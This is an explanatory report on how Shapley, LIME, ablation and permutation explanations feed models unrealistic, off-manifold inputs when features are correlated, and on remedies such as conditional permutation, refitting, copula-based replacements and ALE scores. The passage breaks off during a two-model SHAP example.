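# Off-manifold perturbations in Shapley, ablation and permutation explanations

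## What do perturbation explanations feed to a model, and why are the inputs unrealistic?

A neural network can have millions of parameters, and a random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, so nobody can inspect either model and see why it gave a particular patient a high risk score. Perturbation explanations instead change the input, run the model again and record how much the output changes. They usually give each feature (an input variable such as age, a pixel or a word) an attribution, which is a score that measures how much the feature contributed to the prediction.

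In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published methods that remove features from a model and measure the effect. Permutation importance, LIME and SHAP are the best known. SHAP is among the most widely used methods for explaining a model after training, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026).

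Features usually depend on one another. For example, tall people tend to be heavy, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. If any of these methods changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, the new input may be one that almost never occurs in real data. Researchers call such inputs off-manifold.

### Why a removed feature needs a stand-in

A trained model is a function $f(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, and most models need a value for every input. Almost every method therefore removes a feature by keeping the original model and replacing the feature's value with a substitute. One alternative is to train a new model without the feature. But measuring the effect of every possible subset of features this way would require $2^d$ models, which is over a million for 20 features, and none of the new models would be the one being explained.

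Covert and colleagues catalogued the values that explanation methods substitute for removed features. Some methods use zero. Others use a default value that the user picks, such as grey for a pixel. Others blur part of an image or draw a replacement at random from the data. A few train a second model to generate a plausible replacement. It is hard to find a value that only marks a feature as missing. For example, a zero in a column of Celsius body temperatures describes a patient at the freezing point of water.

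Two explanations of the same prediction can differ simply because they use different stand-ins. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a small example. The model multiplies two numbers, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, and the case to explain is $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. With $(0,0)$ as the reference point that supplies the stand-ins, each feature gets half the credit, since the output stays at zero until both have changed. With $(1,0)$ as the reference point, the second feature gets all the credit, because the first has the same value in the reference as in the case. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the case with different reference points.

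### Permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001, for random forests, and Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, restate his definition. It starts with a trained model and a table of $N$ cases whose true outcomes $y_i$ are known. First compute the model's loss $L$, a measure of its error, on every row. Then shuffle column $j$, so that each value in it lands in a random row, and leave all the other columns in place. Run the same model on the altered table without retraining it, and compute the loss again. The importance of feature $j$ is the rise:

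$$VI_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with its $j$th value replaced by the shuffled one. If the model relies on the feature, its predictions get worse and the sum is large. The procedure works for any model, has no settings to tune and takes little compute, which explains much of its popularity.

The shuffled column contains the same real values as before, but each row now has one value from another case. Such a row is a spliced input, meaning that some of its feature values come from one case and the others from another.

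### LIME

Permutation importance gives each feature one score for a whole data set, whereas LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). LIME divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or the patches of an image. It then generates many altered copies of the input. For each copy, it picks at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones. It deletes the other words from a document and turns the other patches of an image grey. The model produces an output for every copy.

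Finally LIME fits a simple linear model $g$ to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

$$\min_g\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

The list $z'$ of ones and zeros records which parts were kept in the copy $z$. $D$ is a distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations; in practice it caps the number of parts with a nonzero coefficient. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

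LIME can find real faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

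For tabular data, as Covert and colleagues describe it, LIME replaces each removed feature separately with a value unlike the original. It replaces a category with a different category. For a continuous feature, LIME by default divides the range into bins, picks a bin that doesn't contain the original value and draws a number from it. Because LIME replaces each feature independently of the others, it will produce many unrealistic rows when columns are strongly related.

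The weight $\pi_x$ does not screen out these unrealistic copies. It measures distance from the case being explained, and a very close copy can still be absurd. For example, changing only the pregnancy entry in a man's medical record alters one field out of perhaps fifty.

### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its players, given what every smaller group of them would have earned. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to individual predictions, as a few researchers had done before them. The features are the players and the model's output is the earnings.

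The calculation needs a number for every coalition $S$, meaning every set of features treated as known. The rule that supplies this number is the value function $v(S)$. Given a value function, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is now the set of all $d$ features. The bracket is the change in value when feature $i$ joins the coalition. The fraction in front looks forbidding but has a simple meaning. Put the features in a random order; the fraction is the probability that the features ahead of $i$ are exactly those in $S$. So $\phi_i$ is the average effect of adding feature $i$, over all the orders in which one could add the features. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for this case and $v(\varnothing)$, the value with no feature known.

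None of this settles what $v(S)$ is when the model needs all $d$ features. The usual software fills the absent ones from background data. It keeps the known features $x_S$ from the case, takes the absent ones from a background row $X'$, runs the model, and averages over many background rows:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X'_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $\bar S$ stands for the absent features. Suppose the case is a 70-year-old man, and the coalition contains age and sex but not pregnancy status. If the background row belongs to a pregnant 30-year-old woman, the model receives an input describing a pregnant 70-year-old man.

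Shapley values of this kind are called marginal, interventional or off-manifold. The perturbed inputs preserve relationships among the known features, and among the absent features when one background row supplies all their values, but they break relationships between known and absent features.

In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee instead defined $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known values, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, so a man's record would never be filled in with a pregnancy. To make the calculation practical, they then assumed that features are independent, which turns this definition into the formula above. Researchers have long disputed whether that formula is a shortcut or the better definition.

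A full Shapley calculation needs all $2^d$ coalitions, so in practice software samples them. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression of the LIME type gives exactly the Shapley values if each coalition has the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

and there is no complexity penalty. They called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has weight 0.05 and a coalition of ten has about one millionth.

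### Deleting pixels and words

Deletion methods are the simplest of the lot. In occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image classifiers in 2014, a patch slides across the picture, and at each position $p$ the score is the drop in the model's output:

$$\phi_p=f(x)-f(x\text{ with patch }p\text{ covered})$$

In terms of the previous formula, this is the contribution of one group of features to a single coalition, which contains all the other features. A related method, RISE, covers the image with many random masks and gives each pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. For text, the equivalent is to drop a word or replace it with a filler.

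Blurring is another way to remove information from an image, but Covert and colleagues point out that a large, smooth object such as a mountain remains visible after blurring.

Researchers also use deletion to test other explanations. They remove pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plot the model's output after each removal. If the pixels with the highest attribution are the ones that matter, the curve should fall quickly. By the last steps, the input is a mostly blank picture.

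Researchers can do the same to the activations inside a neural network by replacing the output of an internal component and then running the rest of the network.

### The data manifold

Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, make this precise. Suppose that a few hidden quantities $z_1,\dots,z_k$ generate all $n$ features, up to a little noise:

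$$x_i=g_i(z_1,\dots,z_k;\epsilon_i),\qquad i=1,\dots,n$$

If the noise is small, a data point can move in only $k$ directions and still look like data. The points therefore lie close to a $k$-dimensional surface in the $n$-dimensional space, called the data manifold, which is defined by $n-k$ equations $\Psi_m(x_1,\dots,x_n)=0$ that relate the features to each other. For example, Frye and colleagues use a data set that describes abalone, a kind of shellfish, by four weights and three lengths. These seven measurements are so tightly correlated that the animals vary almost entirely along a single scale from small to large. A splice can easily combine the shell of a big abalone with the weight of a small one.

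In less tidy cases, people use the phrase loosely to mean all inputs with appreciable probability. Yes/no features don't form a smooth surface, but the idea still applies because some combinations of their values occur and others don't.

How far a perturbed input lies from real data varies a great deal, and it helps to separate three situations.

Some inputs are impossible. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Permuting the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men. In a table of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with 100 pregnancies, about 50 of the pregnancies end up in men's rows.

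Other inputs are possible but rare. Hooker and Mentch also simulate two features that are each uniform between 0 and 1 and have a strong positive dependence, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. By this report's estimate, fewer than one unshuffled row in a hundred million would have the first feature in its top tenth and the second in its bottom tenth. After one feature is shuffled, about one row in a hundred does. The model has little or no training data near such points, so its predictions there are extrapolations.

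Many perturbed inputs are realistic. When pregnancy values are shuffled, about half of the pregnancies land in women's rows, and the resulting records look much like any others. Dropping "very" from "a very good film" leaves "a good film", a common phrase in reviews.

Whether a combination of feature values is rare or ordinary depends on the training set. A combination that occurs once in a thousand cases has about a hundred examples in a table of 100,000 rows, and about one in a table of 1,000. Greyed-out images are hard to classify as either. Some real photographs contain a flat grey rectangle, but a training set of holiday photos probably has none.

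### Ten pairs of features

How often does a method produce impossible inputs? A toy case makes it possible to count. The arithmetic here is this text's own.

Suppose two yes/no features, A and B, always agree, and each equals 1 in half the rows. The real data then contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Shuffling A's column leaves each row's B unchanged but gives the row an A that matches B with probability one half. On average, half the rows become $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$, combinations that never occur in the real data.

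The shuffle leaves the other half of the rows unchanged, because a value of A that matches B is the value the row started with. These rows' loss stays the same and they add nothing to the sum, so A's whole importance score comes from the impossible rows.

SHAP does something similar with the same pair. For the case $(1,1)$, the formulas above give

$$\phi_A=\tfrac14\big[f(1,1)-f(0,0)+f(1,0)-f(0,1)\big],\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac14\big[f(1,1)-f(0,0)+f(0,1)-f(1,0)\big]$$

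The two attributions add up to $\tfrac12[f(1,1)-f(0,0)]$, which involves only real inputs. Their difference is $\tfrac12[f(1,0)-f(0,1)]$, which involves only impossible ones, so the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur determines how A and B share the total credit.

Splices are more likely to be impossible when there are more such pairs. Suppose there are ten independent pairs, for 20 features in all, and a coalition keeps one member of each pair from the case and fills in the other ten features from a background row. Each pair has an even chance of matching, so the chance that all ten match is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the model receives an input that cannot exist.

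That is the worst kind of coalition, and most split fewer pairs. If a coin flip decides whether each feature is known, a given pair is consistent with probability 3/4, and all ten are with probability $(3/4)^{10}$, about 5.6%. The random orders in the Shapley formula produce possible inputs more often, because they make every coalition size equally likely, and very small or very large coalitions split few pairs. Averaged over those orders, about one spliced input in five is possible.

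Permutation importance is less sensitive to the number of features. It shuffles one column at a time, so it breaks only one pair, and half the rows stay intact however many other pairs there are. LIME for tables does worse on each pair that it splits, because it always replaces a yes/no value with its opposite. A copy that keeps A and replaces B is therefore always impossible.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the training rows but does not directly constrain its output elsewhere, so its output for a pregnant man, or for $(0,1)$, depends on how the learning algorithm happened to generalize from those rows. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that such combinations were absent from training and that the model will probably never receive similar inputs in use. The explanation methods still count these outputs. Permutation importance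 weights the loss on every shuffled row equally, the SHAP average does not give unrealistic splices less weight, and LIME reduces an input's weight only for its distance from the case being explained. An attribution for a real patient therefore partly reflects the model's output for patients who could not exist.

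## How does shuffling correlated features distort importance scores?

Permutation importance is a good place to measure the damage, because researchers can write a formula for the outcome, generate data from it and check the scores against the formula. Hooker and Mentch did this with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\epsilon$$

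The noise $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Eight of the features are independent of all the others, while a Gaussian copula links $x_1$ to $x_2$. The copula draws two normal variables with a chosen correlation and converts each to its quantile, so both features stay uniform but can be correlated. Hooker and Mentch set the correlation to 0 in one version and 0.9 in the other. For each, they generated 2,000 rows, trained a random forest, a linear regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They ran this procedure 50 times and averaged the ranks.

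The first five features have the same coefficient and the same spread, so they should tie in importance. They did at correlation 0 under all three models. At 0.9, $x_1$ and $x_2$ ranked above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ under the random forest and the neural network, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is 1.2. The ranking under linear regression did not change.

More data reduces this distortion but doesn't always remove it. In a follow-up, Hooker and Mentch cut the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and tried seven correlations and sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, correlation caused the pair to rank above the three features with coefficient 1. As the sample grew, this error disappeared when the correlation was weak, but only shrank when it was strong. Under strong correlation, the pair's average rank, counting up from the least important feature, never fell below 5,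 although it should have been 4.

### Predictions in the empty corners

To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch used a simpler formula, $y=x_1+\epsilon$, in which $x_2$ has no effect. They again gave the two features a correlation of 0.9 and trained random forests on 200 points. The points lie along the diagonal of a square, so shuffling $x_2$ moves some rows into the nearly empty corners where one feature is high and the other low.

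A decision tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each one. Suppose shuffling changes $x_2$ to 0.9 in a row at $(0.1,0.1)$, where the forest correctly predicts about 0.1. There are no training points near $(0.1,0.9)$, so the rectangle that covers it must extend to points farther away. If the tree cut on $x_1$, the rectangle is tall and narrow and includes points near $(0.1,0.1)$, so the prediction stays near 0.1. If the tree cut on $x_2$, the rectangle is wide and flat and includes points near $(0.9,0.9)$, so the prediction jumps to about 0.9. Many trees cut on $x_2$ because a random forest considers only a random subset of the features at each split, and $x_2$ is a good substitute when $x_1$ is not in the subset. The forest averages both kinds of tree and predicts something in between. The loss rises, and $x_2$ receives a positive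 importance score although it has no effect on the outcome.

This explains how an irrelevant feature gains importance from its neighbour, but in the ten-feature simulation both members of the pair matter and both scores went up. Hooker and Mentch point to a further effect to explain this increase. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ move together, a cut on either one captures much of the effect of both, so the trees cut on the pair more often, which makes the rectangles smaller. Large rectangles flatten the relationship near the ends of a feature's range, because they average extreme points with more moderate ones. This flattening affects the correlated pair less than the other features, so the pair's scores are larger.

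Neural networks instead make erratic predictions away from the data. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the two-feature data, the networks' predictions agreed where there were data, but the spread between them grew sharply away from the diagonal. Squared error increases with deviations in either direction, so erratic predictions in the corners add to the importance score even if they are right on average. Hooker and Mentch compare the networks to high-degree polynomials, which fit the data well and then swing wildly just outside it.

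Networks differ in how badly they behave on off-manifold inputs. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the ten-feature simulation with their own software. Their network's error on new data was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so it had learned the formula almost perfectly. Its scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ at correlation 0.9 were close to those at correlation 0. Only the random forest inflated the scores for these two features.

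### What the score is for a linear model

For a linear regression the score has an exact formula, which Hooker and Mentch prove in a few lines. Write $\hat\beta_j$ for the fitted coefficient of feature $j$. Under squared error, the rise in loss on row $i$ is

$$\big(f(x_i)-f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)^2+2\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\big(f(x_i)-f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)$$

The second term averages out to zero over the rows and shuffles, because least squares leaves residuals that have no correlation with any feature. In the first term, the two predictions differ only in feature $j$, so the term is $\hat\beta_j^2(x_{ij}-x_{ij}^{\pi})^2$. The average squared gap between a value and a randomly chosen other value is twice the variance. The expected score is therefore

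$$\mathbb{E}\big[VI_j\big]=2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$$

The other features do not appear in this formula, so correlation cannot change the score. Uniform features have a variance of 1/12, so in the simulation a coefficient of 1 gives a score of 0.167 per row and a coefficient of 1.5 gives 0.375.

The linear regression still extrapolates, because shuffling produces points in the same empty corners. It predicts well there only because the true formula is also linear, so the plane fitted along the diagonal is correct elsewhere.

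### Conditional permutation and refitting

There are two general ways to avoid evaluating the model on unrealistic combinations of feature values. One is to replace the feature with a more plausible value. Conditional permutation does this by drawing the new value of feature $j$ from its distribution given the other features in that row. For a row with $x_2=0.1$, the new $x_1$ will probably be near 0.1. The importance is again the rise in the trained model's loss. Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests in 2008.

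The other way is to train again. Drop-and-refit importance deletes the column, trains a new model $f^{-j}$ on what remains, and compares the losses:

$$VI_j^{D}=\sum_i\Big[L\big(y_i,f^{-j}(x_i)\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Permute-and-refit importance shuffles the column and trains a new model on the shuffled table. The new model learns to ignore the shuffled column, which is now noise. Keeping this column instead of dropping it leaves the number of features unchanged, which makes the comparison between the two models fairer. Neither method requires a model to predict far from its training data, but the refitted model is not the one that needs explaining.

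All of these methods take more work than shuffling. Conditional permutation needs a model of how the features depend on each other, and refitting needs a second model of the outcome. When Hooker and Mentch published a revised version of their paper with Siyu Zhou in 2021, they wrote in the title that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

For a linear regression, the conditional score replaces the feature's variance with its variance given the others:

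$$\mathbb{E}\big[VI_j^{C}\big]=2\beta_j^2\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,-j})$$

Both refitting scores equal half of this, apart from a small error from estimating the coefficients. (The 2019 preprint prints the refitting scores with the wrong sign and gives permute-and-refit an extra factor of two.) A refitted model uses the best prediction of the missing feature's contribution, so its squared error is one conditional variance. A conditional permutation uses a random plausible value instead, which adds a second conditional variance.

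Suppose the model is $f=x_1+x_2$, where both features are normal with variance 1. If their correlation is 0.9, then knowing one leaves the other with a variance of $1-0.9^2=0.19$. The scores per row are:

| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle $x_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation of $x_1$ | 2 | 0.38 |
| Drop $x_1$ and refit, or permute and refit | 1 | 0.19 |
| Shuffle $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | 4 | 7.6 |

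The method in the last row shuffles the two features as a pair, so it creates no implausible combinations. At correlation 0.9, the pair's score is larger than the sum of the two features' separate scores under any other method, and ten times the sum of their conditional scores.

### Temperature and bicycle rentals

Hooker and Mentch also compared shuffling with refitting on a public data set of hourly bicycle rentals. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals from 14 features, then ranked the features by the standard permutation score for forests and by permute-and-refit. Many features had similar ranks under both methods, but temperature ranked high under shuffling and low after refitting. Someone who used the shuffling scores to select features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which improves accuracy more.

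This comparison shows that a forest can predict rentals nearly as well when the temperature column is noise, which is unsurprising because the same table records the season, the month and a "feels like" temperature. It can't show that the high rank was an error of extrapolation, because the original forest may still use temperature a great deal and the data set has no known coefficients to check against.

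### Low scores for features that the model uses

In the worked example, the conditional score of $x_1$ falls from 2 to 0.38 as the correlation rises to 0.9, even though the model is unchanged and raising $x_1$ by one unit still raises the prediction by one unit. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect. A correlated feature scores low because the features it is correlated with can make up for its absence.

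*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) considers the extreme case of two perfectly correlated features, $x_2=x_1$, and the model $f=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$. Given $x_2$, $x_1$ can take only one value, so conditional permutation leaves it unchanged and its score is zero. By symmetry, $x_2$ also scores zero. But the function depends on both features, since $f(0,0)=0$ and $f(2,0)=1$. Dropping either column and refitting doesn't worsen the predictions either. An analyst who deleted every feature with a score of zero would delete both and lose all the information.

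Astronomers who use ground-based gamma-ray telescopes have features of this kind. These telescopes photograph the faint flashes that gamma rays cause in the atmosphere, and software reduces each picture to a few numbers. One of them is a density, which *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) defines as

$$\text{DENS}=\log_{10}\frac{\text{SIZE}}{\text{WIDTH}\times\text{LENGTH}}$$

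Shuffling the density column produces pictures whose density is inconsistent with their size, width and length. Conditional permutation leaves density unchanged, because the other three columns determine it exactly, so density scores zero no matter how heavily the model relies on it.

Whether a low conditional score is a fault depends on what the analyst wants to know. A low score is useful to a hospital that is deciding whether to keep paying for a blood test and wants to know how much accuracy it would lose, given everything else it measures. If the laboratory instead starts returning random results for that test while the other measurements remain correct, the loss in accuracy will be much closer to the shuffling score, because the spliced inputs then really occur.

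Importance scores from refitting also depend on the type of model. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which $x_1$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1, $x_2=x_1^2$, and the outcome equals $x_2$. The second feature contains no information beyond the first, but a linear regression on $x_1$ alone cannot produce a square, so dropping $x_2$ and refitting raises the loss. A sufficiently flexible model could learn the square from $x_1$, so its loss would not rise.

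Hooker and Mentch suggest correcting for the compensation effect by dividing the conditional score by the share of variance that the other features leave unexplained. In the worked example, $0.38/0.19$ restores the 2. The correction is exact only for linear models, and it fails for identical features, where it divides zero by zero. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and refit, but with many features there are a lot of pairs to try.

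The documentation of the R package *xplainfi* (2026) describes an intermediate score called relative feature importance. The analyst picks a set $G$ of other features and draws the replacement for feature $j$ from its distribution given $G$ alone. If $G$ is empty, this is ordinary shuffling, and if $G$ contains all the other features, it is conditional permutation. For the telescope data, one could condition on everything except the size, width and length, which would give the density a score above zero. Some of the resulting pictures would again be impossible.

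### A test for extrapolation in random forests

Shuffling takes much less compute than the alternatives, so it would help to know when it is safe. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a statistical test for random forests. A forest's prediction at a point is an average over the training points that share a leaf with it, so the test measures extrapolation as the average distance from the point to those training points. This distance grows if shuffling a feature moves rows into empty regions.

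Shuffling even an independent feature normally increases the distance somewhat, so the test needs a reference. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers between 0 and 1, unrelated to the rest of the data. After training, the analyst shuffles each feature in turn and compares the distances with those from shuffling the random column. The test then randomly swaps the feature and random-column labels within each row, many times, to see how often chance alone gives a difference as large as the real one. A small p-value indicates that shuffling the feature pushes the forest further from its data than shuffling the random column does.

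Foote and Krizanc tried the test on simulated data sets of 500 rows, where the outcome was a sum of eight features. When two features had a correlation of 0.75, their p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. The test also flagged a pair with no correlation, $x_1=\sin\theta$ and $x_2=\cos\theta$ for a random angle $\theta$. These points lie on a circle, and shuffling moves them off it. In a third data set, two blocks of three features had a correlation of 0.75 within each block, and two features were independent. Shuffling ranked the two independent features last, while conditional permutation ranked them first.

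For that third data set, neither ranking matches the coefficients, which are all equal. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the truth and the excess of the shuffling score as inflation. But if two unit-variance features have a correlation of 0.75, even a perfect model with no extrapolation errors would give each a score of 2 under shuffling and about 0.88 under conditional permutation. So part of the gap between the two scores doesn't come from extrapolation. This problem doesn't affect the p-values, because the test measures distances and doesn't use the conditional scores.

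On a real data set of 178 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements, the test's p-values were lowest for proline, flavonoids, colour intensity and alcohol. Shuffling ranked these four features as most important, and their shuffling scores exceeded their conditional scores by the most.

The test breaks down when there are many features, because distances between points in high dimensions all become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows and 10 to 250 features, the p-values of dependent features rose as features were added, whichever distance measure Foote and Krizanc used. They suggest first compressing the features into a few combinations, each built from a limited number of the originals. They tried this on gene activity in prostate tissue, compressing 630 of the 12,600 genes into seven combinations. The three combinations with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between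 shuffling and conditional scores, although the test set of 34 patients is too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Drawing realistic replacements

If the test finds extrapolation, the analyst needs conditional values, but the conditional distribution is unknown in real data. Hooker and Mentch could calculate it in their simulation because they had chosen the copula. A common method is to predict feature $j$ from the other features with a regression, shuffle the residuals among the rows, and add them back to the predictions. This works if the residuals are independent of the other features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) calls this assumption restrictive in general, but notes that it holds for features with a joint normal distribution. That paper also includes a factor of one half in its definition of the conditional score, which makes the score agree with the refitting scores.

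The recipe can still produce impossible values. Borgonovo and colleagues show this for two uniform features with a correlation of 0.95: some of the new points land outside the square altogether, because a predicted value near 1 plus a positive error exceeds 1. Their remedy is to do the shuffling on a different scale:

1. Convert each feature to its quantiles, and the quantiles to the matching values of a standard normal variable.
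2. Predict the transformed feature $j$ from the other transformed features, shuffle the errors and add them back.
3. Convert the result back to the original scale.

The last step can only return values within the feature's observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features, the new rows have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. They prove a similar result for a variant that uses knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, made without using the outcome, such that swapping the feature for its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the features and their copies unchanged.

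The copula condition is strong. Under a Gaussian copula, two features with no correlation on the normal scale are independent, but the sine and cosine that form the circle in the TRIP simulation are uncorrelated and dependent. The regression in step 2 has no predictive power there, since for any value of the cosine the sine is equally likely to be positive or negative. The errors then equal the feature itself, so the method reduces to ordinary shuffling and produces the same kind of impossible points. A Gaussian copula also cannot rule out pregnant men unless the correlation is perfect; it can only make them rare.

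The ten-feature simulation satisfies the condition, and the method worked as intended there. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that the correct conditional score for $x_1$ and $x_2$ falls from 0.1667 at correlation 0 to 0.0332 at correlation 0.9. At 0.9, these two features score lower than $x_7$, although their coefficients are 1 and its coefficient is 0.5. With the Gaussian transformation, the scores for the linear regression and the neural network came close to the correct values, while the forest's scores varied more.

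The gap between the ordinary and conditional scores includes more than extrapolation error. Ordinary shuffling gives the linear regression a score of about 0.167 for $x_1$, five times the conditional value, even though the linear regression makes no extrapolation error here. Its two scores differ because they measure different things. For the random forest, the excess over 0.167 does come from bad predictions in the corners.

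Bad predictions can dominate the score, however, as they did with the Boston Housing data. The data set has 506 entries with 13 features, and the outcome is the value of owner-occupied homes in thousands of dollars. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that also included the product of every pair of features. It was the most accurate of their three chosen models on held-out data, with an $R^2$ of about 0.92. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the home values is 84, so on the shuffled rows the model did much worse than guessing the average for every home. With the Gaussian transformation, the zoning feature's score dropped to 0.72, and the most important features became highway access and the property-tax rate.

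SHAP had the same problem with this model. For a home worth 8.8 and predicted at 6.0, the tax rate received an attribution of 448, and one of the predictions used to calculate it was about $-1000$, or minus a million dollars. The random forest suffered much less. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so its predictions in an empty region can be wrong but cannot fall outside the range of those outcomes. The model with products of features has no such limit, and its accuracy on real homes did not reveal the problem.

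The repaired scores differ widely, though. The knockoff variant gave the zoning feature a score of 54, 75 times the 0.72 from the other method. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the two methods estimate the same quantity if the copula condition holds, so either the condition fails in these data or the estimates are very unstable with 506 rows and a model that extrapolates this badly. Either way, it would be rash to rely on the exact figures, although both scores suggest that 220 is far too high.

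### Small steps instead of replacements

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, think researchers have worried too much about extrapolation and too little about compensation. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou recommended conditional permutation over shuffling. Zhu and Apley respond that understating a feature's importance is just as serious as extrapolating, partly because correlations don't always last. If someone can later control two features separately, each feature's own effect on the prediction is what matters.

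Their alternative builds on accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley and Zhu introduced in 2020 for plotting a feature's effect. ALE divides the feature's range into narrow bins. It moves the feature from one edge of the bin to the other for each row in that bin, keeps the other features fixed, and records the change in the prediction. Each row moves only a short distance, so it stays near the data. Adding up the changes from bin to bin gives the effect over the whole range. For their importance score, Zhu and Apley add up the changes of individual rows along paths through the data and take the variance of the resulting curves. If the model is a sum of separate effects, the score depends only on the feature's own effect. For a linear regression, it is $\beta_j^2$ times the feature's variance, regardless of its correlation with other features.

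In the experiments, the new scores gave rankings close to those from shuffling and marginal Shapley values when the model extrapolated well, with a fraction of the computation. When it extrapolated badly, the new scores were closer to the known effects than those of the other two methods.

Borgonovo and colleagues devised two ALE scores but were less satisfied with them. One takes half the average squared change across a bin. For a linear regression on a feature between 0 and 1, that is half of $\beta_j^2$ times the squared bin width, so using ten times as many bins makes the score a hundred times smaller. In the ten-feature simulation, both its values and its ranking were far from those of the correct conditional scores. The other score divides each change by the bin width and so measures slopes. At correlation 0.9, it ranked the correlated pair level with the three independent features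 whose coefficient is also 1. The pair ranks well below those three in Borgonovo and colleagues' benchmark, but the coefficients in Hooker and Mentch's formula imply a tie.

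## Why can two models that agree on all real data get different explanations?

Training hardly constrains a model away from its data, so two models can agree on every real input and disagree on inputs spliced together from real ones. Frye and colleagues use this fact to make a general argument against marginal Shapley values. The smallest example has only two features.

### Two models for a pair of identical features

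Take again the two yes/no features that always agree, perhaps because two databases record the same fact. Consider two models:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1,\qquad h(x_1,x_2)=2x_1-x_2$$

| Input | In real data? | $f$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | −1 |

No test on real data can distinguish $f$ from $h$. To explain the prediction for $(1,1)$, SHAP computes a value for each coalition of known features. When only $x_1$ is known, marginal filling keeps $x_1=1$ and draws $x_2$ from the background data, where it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output of $h$ is then 2 or 1, so the coalition's value is the average, 1.5. Conditional filling always sets $x_2$ to 1 because the features agree, so the value is 1.

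| Known features | $f$, marginal | $h$, marginal | $f$ or $h$, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over the two possible orders, the marginal values for $h$ are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(1.5-0.5)+(1-0)\big]=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(0-0.5)+(1-1.5)\big]=-0.5$$

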